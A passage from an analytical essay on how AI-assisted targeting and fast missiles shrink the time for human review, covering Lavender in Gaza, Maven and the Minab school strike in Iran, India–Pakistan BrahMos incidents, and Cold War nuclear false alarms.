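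Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, scholars of law and the ethics of technology, examine these reports in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (2026). Automation reportedly raised output "from 50 targets a year to 100 targets a day". A source compared the work to a factory and said that staff had no time to examine a target in depth and that superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. In the later article, a source who reviewed Lavender's choices reported spending about 20 seconds on each, mainly to check that the target was male. The system reportedly made errors in about 10 per cent of cases, sometimes selecting people with little or no connection to a militant group.

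In its April 2024 response to the Lavender investigation, the Israeli army denied using any AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its procedures required analysts to examine each target independently. That requirement could have existed alongside the alleged 20-second reviews, since officers under pressure may rush an examination that written procedures require. Outsiders cannot tell how common such short reviews were, because the 20-second figure comes from individual officers' accounts of their own work.

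If the reported check was typical, what reviewers checked was as much of a problem as how briefly they checked it. Suppose the software marks 1,000 people and is wrong about 100 of them. Confirming that each target is male would catch the women among those 100, but it would pass every man the software had wrongly linked to a militant group. Spending longer on the same check would not help. The reviewer would need separate evidence about what the man had done, just as the Patriot crews in 2003 needed a check that did not depend on their own radar.

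Amoroso and colleagues conclude that Israel broke the laws of war by accepting the virtual certainty of attacking people it had no right to attack. Their legal argument relies on disputed press reports, and no court finding supports it. The 10 per cent error rate also needs to be compared with that of analysts working without software, who make mistakes too. The reviewers' reported behaviour is more troubling than the error rate itself, since their superiors reportedly knew the rate and still rewarded volume.

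### A thousand targets on the first day in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Official US figures cover the number of targets hit, but not the time anyone spent reviewing them. On 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the region, said his forces had hit more than 5,500 targets. DefenseScoop also reported his promise that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and when, and his statement that AI tools could turn processes of hours or days into seconds. A White House count of 8 April, reported in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, put the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

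According to CSIS, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, ten times what had been possible before. *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), by Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, found that the United States and Israel were hitting more targets per day than in any of their campaigns of recent decades. Israel hit about half as many a day at the start of its Gaza campaign. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the American rate had settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks, and that neither the Pentagon nor Palantir would comment on Maven's performance.

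According to Rudaw, Palantir's chief technology officer claimed that preparing a thousand targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, and one person two weeks in 2026. Palantir has a commercial interest in this claim, but if it is accurate, a person working 12 hours a day for those two weeks would have 168 hours, or about ten minutes per target.

Strikes on the first day hit, among other places, the Shajarah Tayyiba elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The Washington Post found that the school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards naval base, but a wall had separated it from the base since 2015. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry indicated that the US military had hit the school, probably because of an intelligence error. The building was on an American target list, and one person familiar with the strike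 said it was listed as a factory.

Three people familiar with US vetting told the paper that older targets might not have received a fresh check, given the speed and scale of the operation. In July 2026, Cohen reported in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two of Cohen's unnamed sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds, citing CNN's earlier coverage, that the warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform.

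The public evidence does not establish that overreliance on AI caused the civilian deaths at Minab, although critics blamed it for civilian deaths in Iran. A former senior defence official warned The Washington Post against assuming that Maven was responsible, because the United States had spent decades compiling targets in Iran and this one was probably already on a list. A US official told Cohen that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. The Pentagon still had not released its investigation in early July. Based on the reporting so far, it is more likely that people ignored a correct warning because they were in a hurry.

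### Inherent and induced scarcity of time

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish between inherent and induced scarcity of time, which separates these cases from air defence. Time is inherently scarce when the threat imposes the deadline. Their example is warning of a nuclear attack, where a missile typically lands less than 30 minutes after launch. Commanders induce scarcity when they make people keep pace with the machine's output, as the officers in Gaza described.

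Induced scarcity is easy to see in a calculation. The average time that a force can give to each target is

$$t_{\text{review}} = \frac{\text{number of reviewers} \times \text{hours each one works}}{\text{number of targets}}$$

A hypothetical cell of 20 people who do nothing but review targets for 12 hours a day has 240 working hours a day between them. With 1,000 targets, they can spend a little over 14 minutes on each. With 100, they can spend almost two and a half hours. Having ten times as many reviewers would increase the time per target as much as cutting the number of targets to a tenth. The enemy doesn't control the number of reviewers, their hours or the number of targets, whereas the ship's crew in the earlier example could do nothing about the missile's speed.

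Commanders can change how much time each decision gets, which weakens the premise that a machine must act wherever a decision allows less time than human judgement needs. A commander who doubles the number of targets halves the time for each one and can then cite the shortage as a reason to automate. This can also leave a headquarters with less time than a gun crew, when it should have more. Choosing targets for a bombing campaign is work for a headquarters, but the reported 20 seconds in Gaza is a third of the minute that the Patriot crew had before it fired on the British Tornado.

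Commanders do have reasons to hurry, though. A mobile missile launcher may fire and drive away within minutes, so a commander who wants to hit it has to act within that time. At the start of a war, moving fast is more of a choice, but it can let an attacker strike many places before the enemy disperses or shoots back. Two people familiar with Maven's use in Iran told The Washington Post that the tool had reduced Iran's ability to counterstrike, and fewer Iranian missiles presumably meant fewer deaths among the people they were aimed at.

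The reason for haste has to apply to the particular target, and it is hard to see how it applied to a building that had stood in the same place for years. The United States and Israel had also chosen the day the war began, after "thousands of hours" of preparing targets. If the list was too long to check by then, commanders could have struck the launchers first. Doubtful buildings could not move, so those strikes could have waited until someone had looked at recent satellite pictures, though commanders might have lost some surprise.

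The distinction between choosing speed and facing a physical limit is harder to draw when both sides are fast. When one side chooses to act faster, it imposes a physical limit on the other by leaving it less time, and each can then truthfully say that the enemy leaves it no time. That defence would be stronger in a war between equals than in Gaza or in the first hours over Iran, where the attackers set the pace of the bombing.

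### Why reviewers defer to the machine

More time would not by itself produce better reviews. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an officer who wrongly overrides the software is personally responsible, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the software. Respect for authority also discourages overrides if superiors visibly favour quick approval. Anchoring, the tendency of a first suggestion to pull later judgements towards it, adds to the problem. The officer sees the recommended target immediately but may need an hour to find the reasons to reject it.

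*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, tested automation bias by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some participants then received advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, self-confidence and being told that the adviser was highly competent also affected the results.

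If soldiers respond in the same way, a short introductory course might make them worse reviewers, by giving them enough knowledge to trust the software but too little to doubt it. The experiment cannot settle this, because it compared people who already differed in knowledge and did not train anyone. Its participants were members of the public, with no superior counting their approvals. The pressures that officers described in Gaza would probably push reviewers further towards agreeing with the software than anything in a survey.

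Official assurances about human control do not address any of this. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues for abandoning the phrase "human in the loop", objecting that it sets no minimum quality for the person's involvement. The phrase covers a reviewer who studies a target for a day as well as one who glances at it. Whether someone is in the loop also depends on where one draws it. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead. Cooper's promise that humans make the final decisions has the same problem, since it would be true whether a general had studied every target or signed a list that software had assembled and ranked.

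### Johnson's objection

The argument for a human firebreak assumes that machine work can be kept separate from human judgement and confined to the lower echelons. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, disputes both assumptions and expects the software's predictions and the commander's judgement to blur at every level of command. The software shapes that judgement by determining what the commander sees, for example by ranking a list for approval, and the commander may never learn what it left out. People under stress also hand over more of their thinking than they realise.

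He also argues that tactical decisions have strategic effects, so restricting AI to tactical tasks does little to contain those effects. He says junior leaders become "strategic corporals", whose decisions in a fast fight can affect the whole war, while senior commanders with a live picture of the battlefield become "tactical generals", who are tempted to direct individual engagements from far away. The more they do so, the less practice junior officers get in deciding for themselves, which will matter if an enemy jams communications.

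Johnson also quotes a passage that supports the argument he is attacking. John Boyd held that his OODA loop takes longer at higher levels of an organisation, and that the faster rhythm of the lower levels has to fit within the slower rhythm above. This supports the premise, until now unsupported, that higher-ranking commanders have more time to decide. But Boyd was describing how an organisation stays coherent when each level does its own work. A tactical general takes over decisions from the lower levels and has to make them by the same deadlines.

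The Minab strike supports the claim that tactical decisions can have strategic effects. The school was one of more than a thousand targets on the first day, and the strike on it led to international condemnation, a call for a war-crimes investigation and a demand for answers from some two dozen US senators. Johnson's claim that tactical decisions "invariably" have such effects is too strong, since few of the other 13,000 targets attracted comparable attention. But a commander cannot reliably tell beforehand which target will have them, so a boundary based on rank is unsafe. Neither Hamas nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so these campaigns provide no evidence on whether such an error could set off a nuclear exchange.

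Parts of Johnson's case are dated. He wrote about narrow systems trained for single tasks and argued that they would fail in unfamiliar situations because they lack human intuition, but Maven now includes general-purpose language models that handle a much wider range of questions. His point about blending does not depend on the software being weak, because as recommendations improve, commanders have less reason to question them and the machine's share of the decision grows.

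### More volume or more checking

The best reply to these worries is that software can reduce error as well as save time. CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without any loss of analytical rigour, because people can quickly check the computer's labels, but it gives no error rates to support this. In Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in bad conditions, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. CSIS says the system has improved a great deal since then, so those numbers are a weak guide to its performance in Iran.

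Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalls that before such tools, analysts spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Suppose a target takes 100 hours of work in those proportions, and software then cuts the gathering from 97 hours to 7. The analysts can spend the 90 hours saved on the same target, giving it 93 hours of analysis, or they can prepare ten targets in the original 100 hours, with 3 hours of analysis each. In the second case rigour per target has not fallen, as the software's defenders maintain, but if the rate of mistakes is also unchanged, there will be ten times as many mistakes.

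The record pace in Iran suggests that commanders used much of the time AI saved to strike more targets. They could have used some of it to recheck old targets, a task well suited to software. At Minab, a new wall and separate entrances were visible from above by early 2016, and an outdoor play area by 2017. A program that compared each entry in the target database with recent satellite pictures could have flagged the site for an analyst. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, told The Washington Post that feeding the model current and accurate data is the biggest challenge, and that checks have to keep up as the tempo rises.

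Commanders reportedly bypassed an existing warning about out-of-date targets. An alert does not work as a firebreak if a hurried officer can dismiss it. The platform could instead block an out-of-date target from going forward for approval until a named analyst had verified it again. Commanders would then have to accept a shorter target list on the first day or assign more analysts in the weeks before.

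## Missiles between neighbours: India and Pakistan in 2022 and 2025

Commanders in the Iran campaign could have gained time by attacking fewer targets. India and Pakistan are nuclear-armed neighbours, and the distance between them sets a limit that neither can relax. BrahMos, a cruise missile that India developed with Russia, covers about 0.95 km a second, so a flight of 300 km takes

$$t = \frac{300\ \text{km}}{0.95\ \text{km/s}} \approx 316\ \text{s}$$

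That is about five and a quarter minutes, roughly a sixth of an intercontinental missile's flight time. *India's inadvertent missile launch underscores the risk of accidental nuclear warfare*, by the Indian anti-nuclear coalition CNDP, gives a similar figure of five to ten minutes for a missile from India to reach Islamabad.

Pakistan's leaders would have only part of that time to decide. Suppose a radar detects the missile halfway through its flight, with 158 seconds left. If operators need 30 seconds to confirm the track and 30 to report it to the national command centre, and the centre needs another 60 to get the leaders on a secure line, the leaders have 38 seconds to understand the situation and decide before impact. The detection point and delays are invented, but any realistic values would use up much of the flight.

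India fired a BrahMos into Pakistan by accident in 2022 and used the missile deliberately in 2025. The two cases help show whether impact is the deadline.

### The accidental launch of March 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian Air Force unit was due to move a mobile BrahMos launcher by road as part of an inspection. Procedures required the crew to disconnect the missiles' "combat connectors" first, but the convoy commander did not make sure they had, according to the air force's account to the Delhi High Court, as reported by The Economic Times. One missile fired. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) notes that BrahMos appears to have no self-destruct mechanism, so nobody could abort the flight.

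Pakistan's air force first detected the missile at 18:43:43 local time, when it was 104 km inside India, near the town of Sirsa. It flew southwest, turned northwest, crossed the border at 18:46:45 and crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 18:50:29. It damaged property but injured nobody. Pakistani operators had 6 minutes and 46 seconds between first detection and impact, and the missile was over Pakistan for the last 3 minutes and 44 seconds.

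Pakistan's account of the missile's speed is doubtful. Officers put it at 2.5 to 3 times the speed of sound. But according to Dawn (2022), they also told reporters that the missile covered 124 km inside Pakistan in 3 minutes and 44 seconds at about 40,000 feet. Its average speed would then be 0.55 km a second, less than twice the speed of sound at that height. The missile may have slowed as it ran out of fuel, or one of the figures may be wrong.

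The two countries also disagree about the launch site, which Pakistan placed near Sirsa and India near Ambala, about 175 km away. The Federation of American Scientists finds India's version more likely, because there is a known BrahMos base near Ambala and none near Sirsa. If India is right, the missile had been flying for about three minutes at full speed before Pakistan detected it.

Pakistan did not try to shoot down the missile, and officials explained that their peacetime rules differ from their wartime ones. It is less certain whether Pakistan came close to retaliating. Bloomberg News' *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) reported, from unnamed sources, that Pakistan prepared a similar missile but held back because an initial assessment suggested that something was wrong. In War on the Rocks' *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch*,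 Christopher Clary, a political scientist who studies South Asia, cites accounts that officials considered retaliation until they had examined the crash site. If those accounts are right, officials made the decision after the missile had landed, so its flight time did not limit how long they had to decide.

Pakistan had other evidence of a mistake. In South Asian Voices' *SAV Q&A with Frank O'Donnell*, the analyst points out that there were no matching Indian troop movements or intercepted military "chatter". Pakistan still grounded all military and civilian aircraft for nearly six hours and reportedly kept frontline bases on alert until 14 March.

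Pakistani officials said India did not use the military hotline, and India admitted the launch only on 11 March, two days later. A 1991 agreement obliges each air force to tell the other "without delay" what it learns about an accidental airspace violation. *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (Kimball, 2022) also cites a 2005 agreement, but that one requires advance notice of ballistic missile tests, and this was neither a ballistic missile nor a test.

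The Indian government first blamed a "technical malfunction" and then human error. The Federation of American Scientists says that blaming human error suited India commercially because it had agreed in January to sell BrahMos to the Philippines for about $375 million. The court of inquiry heard 16 witnesses and found that three officers had departed from procedure, and the air force dismissed them in August. One of them, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, has challenged his dismissal in court, alleging that two other officers, one of them an air commodore, overrode safety pop-ups and a bright red warning about firing a live weapon. The air force denies that the air commodore was responsible for the unit's operations and says Sharma was in the launcher and watched everything. In both accounts, people were at the controls and did not stop the launch. The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in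 Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* reports that a government lawyer told the court the accident "could have led to a situation of war".

### The night of 9–10 May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India struck nine sites that it described as terrorist camps, and two nights of drone attacks followed. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), an early reconstruction by Clary, finds that debris from the first day's strikes included parts of BrahMos missiles.

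On the night of 9–10 May, India attacked at least eleven military sites across Pakistan. McClafferty (2026), in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, calls them all air bases, but the Stimson Center's list includes three radar sites. Commercial satellite images confirm strikes at most of the air bases India named. The most sensitive was Nur Khan in Rawalpindi. The Stimson Center puts the strike there at about 2:30 a.m. Pakistan time, and McClafferty puts it half an hour earlier. The headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which plans for the use of Pakistan's nuclear weapons, is in the same military district, a little over a kilometre from the base.

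Former Indian officers told McClafferty that the strike was not aimed at nuclear facilities, though one said its closeness to a nuclear site was "in a sense a message" about India's reach. Pakistan could have read the strike as a sign that India could destroy Pakistan's nuclear command.

Each government also regards its own attacks that night as a reply. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said the attack on Nur Khan "left us with no option but to retaliate", according to a Reuters report carried by BusinessWorld. Indian media reported that India had already intercepted a Pakistani Fatah-II ballistic missile near Sirsa shortly after midnight. The Stimson Center doubts that either side could have been sure whose turn it was to respond.

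At about 7:30 a.m., some five hours after the strike on Nur Khan, Pakistan's military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that decides on the use of nuclear weapons. The announcement was the most overt nuclear signal of the conflict. By 10:30 the defence minister was saying no meeting had been scheduled.

American officials were worried hours before the strike on Nur Khan. At about 9 p.m. Pakistan time on 9 May, Vice President JD Vance phoned the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, to warn of a likely "dramatic escalation". McClafferty cites a press report that US intelligence had picked up signs of a BrahMos launch. India had apparently used BrahMos missiles two days earlier, so a launch alone would not explain the new alarm.

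The fighting stopped later on 10 May. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, spoke to Pakistan's army chief by about 8 a.m. and appears to have won agreement to pursue a ceasefire. At 8:45 Pakistan's director of military operations rang his Indian counterpart on the hotline and got no answer. India says he was in a meeting, while the Stimson Center thinks it more likely that Delhi was deciding what he should say. The two men spoke at 12:45 p.m. and at 3 p.m. agreed on a ceasefire to begin at 4:30. President Trump announced it as the product of American mediation, but India insists the two militaries settled it themselves.

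### Thirty seconds to identify a warhead

In July 2025 Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said the military had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the BrahMos heading for Nur Khan might be carrying a nuclear warhead. NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds To React* (2025) reports that he called this "a dangerous situation" because people on the Pakistani side could have misunderstood. Sanaullah is a politician, and no public radar record or officer's account supports his figure. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia*, an essay on how fast missiles shorten the time for decisions, treats the figure as an unverified perception.

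However, the figure is physically plausible. A BrahMos covers 28 to 43 km in that time. In 2022 Pakistan tracked one for far longer, but that missile was at 40,000 feet. If a missile flies 15 metres above flat ground, a radar at the same height can first detect it about 32 km away, 34 seconds before it arrives. Sanaullah may also have meant the time left after the report reached someone senior, like the 38 seconds in the invented example.

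Experts disagree about whether BrahMos can carry a nuclear warhead. The Federation of American Scientists knows of no public evidence that it can, and US Air Force intelligence has listed it as conventional. *Crisis by Confusion*, from the Pakistani think tank CISS, argues that it is dual-capable because its payload of 200 to 300 kg matches the weight of a compact nuclear warhead, and because India's nuclear command controls some of the aircraft that carry the missile. The payload figure shows only that a warhead might fit, not that India has built one. A radar operator can't settle the question, because radar shows a missile's speed, height and course but not what is inside it. India had the same difficulty with Pakistan's Fatah missiles, which were conventionally armed, because Pakistan also has short-range nuclear weapons.

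When a missile could be carrying a nuclear warhead and has only a short distance to travel, the tactical decision is hard to separate from the strategic one. A Patriot operator in 2003 had to decide whether a symbol was a missile or an aircraft. When a Pakistani operator is tracking a BrahMos, the prime minister also has to judge whether a nuclear war has begun, from the same few seconds of data. Although far more is at stake, a head of government who wanted to act before impact would have no more time than a gun crew.

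### Why both sides could wait

Pakistan could wait until after impact to decide whether to retaliate, since a single missile, even a nuclear one, would presumably have left it able to strike back. Its leaders could not have found out what the warhead was in 30 seconds, but they would have known seconds after it landed. They had hours to decide and used them in both crises. The idea that higher ranks have more time holds here, provided that leaders don't treat the missile's arrival as their deadline.

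McClafferty's 30 interviews with Indian and Pakistani experts, former diplomats and former officers support this. She concludes that both sides saw little incentive to use nuclear weapons first and believed they could control escalation, though Indian and Pakistani interviewees differed over how weak that incentive was. India also avoided moving ground forces in a way that threatened an invasion, which would have crossed one of Pakistan's nuclear red lines. The interviewees were mostly outside the command posts, and they gave their views after the crisis had ended well.

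Waiting would be harder in a worse crisis. In 2022 the absence of troop movements and chatter helped Pakistan recognise an accident, but in May 2025 both were widespread. If the same missile had been launched by accident on the same path then, it would have looked like another attack. A large salvo would also be harder to wait out than a single missile if leaders feared it could destroy their nuclear weapons or cut them off from their forces. India has been storing more missiles in sealed tubes with the warhead already attached, and former officials say some nuclear weapons could be ready within seconds or minutes. The Federation of American Scientists expects Pakistan to respond by shortening its own launch procedures.

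Success may also encourage both sides to go further. Brodie worried in the 1960s about how belief in a firebreak would affect behaviour below it. McClafferty similarly describes each side taking greater conventional risks than in earlier crises because it trusted that the conflict would stay below the nuclear level. One of her interviewees expects the next confrontation to start at the level of escalation where this one ended.

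### Autonomous drones and the loss of warning

Little is publicly known about the use of AI in either country's command posts, and the Stimson Center's reconstruction does not attribute any decision to fire to AI. McClafferty does document AI deepfakes that showed Indian officials apologising and Pakistani leaders admitting defeat. Interviewees on both sides said the volume of contradictory reports made it hard to tell what was authentic. Delaying a decision to wait for better information is less useful if much of the information that arrives is false.

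Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AI's military effects depend more on how organisations absorb it than on what any one model can do. The 2022 accident fits this view because the failure was in a unit's routine and, if Sharma is right, the software had displayed a warning.

On 8 May 2025 India reportedly attacked Pakistani air-defence radars with Israeli-made Harpy drones and a newer variant, the Harop. The Harpy is an autonomous weapon because it circles until it detects a radar's emissions and then dives on the source without an operator's approval. The Harop can do the same or be guided by an operator using its camera, and it is not publicly known how India used it. India said it had "neutralized" a radar in Lahore, while Pakistan acknowledged four injured soldiers and partial damage to equipment.

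Pakistan, too, used drones to wear down air defences. Indian officials counted several hundred attacks by 9 May, and Indian newspapers described most of the drones as cheap models that may have served to clutter radar screens. When hundreds of tracks appear at once, there is a strong reason to automate sorting them, and perhaps shooting at them, but people then have less chance to notice the one that matters.

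The attacks on radars bear most directly on decision time. A destroyed radar gives no warning of the next missile, and the Stimson Center suggests that Pakistani crews may have cut their radar emissions to avoid attracting drones. Either would have delayed detection of the cruise missiles that arrived on 10 May. A weapon released against one radar by the lowest level of command, with no nuclear purpose, can therefore leave leaders with fewer seconds to judge what is coming next.

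## Missile warning and the few minutes left to a head of state

Pakistan could wait for a single missile to land because one missile would not have destroyed its means of striking back. An American president facing a large Russian attack has a reason to decide sooner, because US land-based nuclear missiles sit in fixed silos that Russia can target. The president may have to launch them on warning or lose many of them. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to arrive, but other people and machines use most of that time.

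A 1968 history of Strategic Air Command, which then ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, suggested that firing on warning was the best military response to a possible Soviet submarine attack on the silos. The National Security Archive (2019) also has declassified records of how the option entered the national war plan under presidents Carter and Reagan.

### From launch to impact

Infrared satellites detect a missile's hot exhaust about a minute after launch and send the data to several command centres at once, according to the disarmament group Global Zero (2020). The engines burn for only four to seven minutes. Ground radars then look for the missiles themselves. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) write in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that coastal radars would detect submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and northern radars would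 detect intercontinental ones several minutes later. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) puts the warning from the northern radars of the early 1960s at about 15 minutes, so they would confirm an attack roughly halfway through its flight. Checking satellite data against radar data is called dual phenomenology. Satellites sense heat and radars sense reflected radio waves, so a natural event that causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other.

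Officers assess the evidence in conference calls, which in 1980 had three levels. Duty officers held a missile display conference about any ambiguous signal. If the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command responsible for missile warning, thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference added the president. The Congressional Research Service (2024) describes a similar emergency call today, in which advisers give the president an assessment of the attack and the head of US Strategic Command explains the options for responding. The president can ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, and the military must carry out the order. According to a timeline from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, the president cannot take the order back if the alarm turns out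 to be false.

Carrying out the order takes time too. The Nuclear Threat Initiative puts the launch process for a land-based missile at two minutes. A 1975 RAND report estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. The longer figure matters if warheads are about to explode over the silos.

The table below uses these numbers to calculate the time margin. Flight times for submarine-launched missiles depend on how close the submarine is, and 10 to 15 minutes is a common estimate. The six minutes for assessment come from a 1979 false alarm, so they are only a rough guide to how long officers would take to assess a real attack.

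| Minutes | Land-based missile | Submarine, far | Submarine, near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| Satellite detection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Assessment by officers | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Order and launch | 2 to 7 | 2 to 7 | 2 to 7 |
| Left to reach, brief and hear from the president | 16 to 21 | 1 to 6 | −4 to 1 |

Published estimates of how long the president would have are lower than the 16 to 21 minutes in the first column. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and disarmament specialist, told The Japan Times (2017) that it would be 10 minutes at most. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, estimated three to seven. Waiting for radar confirmation may account for much of the difference. If the officers wait until minute 15 for the northern radars to confirm the attack, and the missiles need seven minutes to get clear, eight minutes remain, some of them taken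 up by waking the president and explaining the options.

A missile launched from a submarine close to the coast can leave a head of state no time to decide. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine-launched missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts, so commanders might have the whole warning system for only a short part of an attack. In a combined attack, the submarine-launched missiles could reach Washington well before the others reached the silos, and the president would then have to decide before the first missiles hit Washington.

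The captain of the *Vincennes* had four minutes to decide about one aircraft, which is within Brzezinski's range for a decision about nuclear war. Analysts checking a building on a target list can often take days. Available time therefore does not rise steadily with rank and stakes, and the most senior person in the chain of command may have less time for the gravest decision than many junior officers have for theirs. In the last column, the premise that machines must act where people are too slow conflicts with the requirement that a human decide on nuclear use.

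### The test data of November 1979

In the middle of the night on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet attack. The National Security Archive later put the number at 1,400 missiles. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that the pattern matched an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and silos, and that it appeared on screens at more than one centre. The cause was software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD could not afterwards reproduce the way the test data had reached the live display.

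William Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a set of White House papers, contains Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to Carter. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, who received data directly from the sensors as well as through NORAD, noticed within 60 seconds that something was wrong. The satellites were working normally and detected no launches. The radars were also working and had detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on NORAD's display. Less than six minutes after the first alarm, a threat assessment conference concluded that the attack was not real. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, it took NORAD eight minutes from the appearance of the data to become confident that there was no attack.

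The alarm thus stopped one level below the conference that would have included the president, but he was nearly told of it by telephone. Robert Gates, later the defense secretary, recounts in his memoirs what Brzezinski told him. Odom, then Brzezinski's military assistant, woke Brzezinski to report about 250 missiles, and called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from phoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing.

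If Gates's account and Brown's are both right, the adviser closest to the president was still hearing about a growing attack after officers at two command posts had begun to doubt it. Each relay takes time, and the officers' doubts had to be passed up through the same relays as the alarm, so a president who joined the call early would have heard the alarm without the correction.

Ten fighters took off before anyone had established whether the warning was real, and so did the aircraft from which the president was supposed to command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews also went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. But Brown told Carter in a memorandum that nobody had ordered any extra alert for US nuclear forces. The memorandum deserves more weight because Brown wrote it for the president within two weeks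 of the warning, although he had an interest in reassuring him.

Brown concluded that the design had worked because it let human judgement override computer mistakes. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less confident, arguing that officials might have been more nervous if Soviet missile tests had coincided with the alarm or if US-Soviet relations had been worse. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was particularly worried by press reports that nobody had told America's top leaders about the alarm. It had stopped where it was supposed to under the procedure, but to Moscow this looked like a lack of control at the top.

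Seven months later, a faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment began replacing zeros with twos in messages reporting the number of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers again saw that the direct sensor feeds showed no missiles, and they noticed that the reported numbers followed no logical pattern and differed between command posts.

Such filtering was routine. Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 147 display conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, and more than 3,700 about other events. Four incidents in that period reached a threat assessment conference, and no incident had ever reached a missile attack conference by the time Hart and Goldwater reported. One was a Soviet missile test in March 1980, with a possible flight path that included Alaska and part of Oregon. Odom (1980) records in *Threat Assessment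 Conference Call on Missile Warning* that he joined the call within a minute and that it ended after five minutes, once officers knew the missiles would land in Kamchatka.

### Petrov's five minutes

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. An alarm reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), Soviet radars could give leaders at most 15 minutes of warning, and the satellites were meant to extend this to perhaps 30.

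Petrov judged the alarm false in less than five minutes, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that his crew tested the equipment and software and found no fault, but that the picture from the satellite's sensors did not confirm a launch. Petrov also drew on what he knew from outside the system. He thought a surprise American attack was unlikely and that a real one would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew that the satellites were new and prone to error. He firmly told his superiors that the alarm was false, then had to wait about 15 more minutes to find out whether he was right. He later told an interviewer for the Sun Journal that he had been "not even close to 100 percent" sure.

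The wait was unavoidable because radar could not yet confirm or rule out an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024) lists the absence of radar detections among his reasons. But missiles launched from the United States would not have come into radar view until about halfway through their flight, so an empty radar screen five minutes after the alarm was consistent with a real attack.

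Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. Forden and colleagues calculated that the satellite, the American missile fields and the sun had lined up so that high clouds over Montana could reflect sunlight toward the satellite. The Soviet Union apparently began using a second satellite the following year to watch the same fields from a different angle.

Petrov was one of several barriers to a nuclear war, although he is usually credited with preventing one. The alarm had apparently gone automatically to the General Staff. Three command centres ranked above his own: those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Podvig finds no evidence that any of them was ready to treat the alarm as real. He argues that even if they had, the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command, which connects the channels for a launch order without ordering a launch. Chatham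 House, a British policy institute, likewise says that Petrov's report may have prevented a preliminary command. Petrov still made a good decision with little information.

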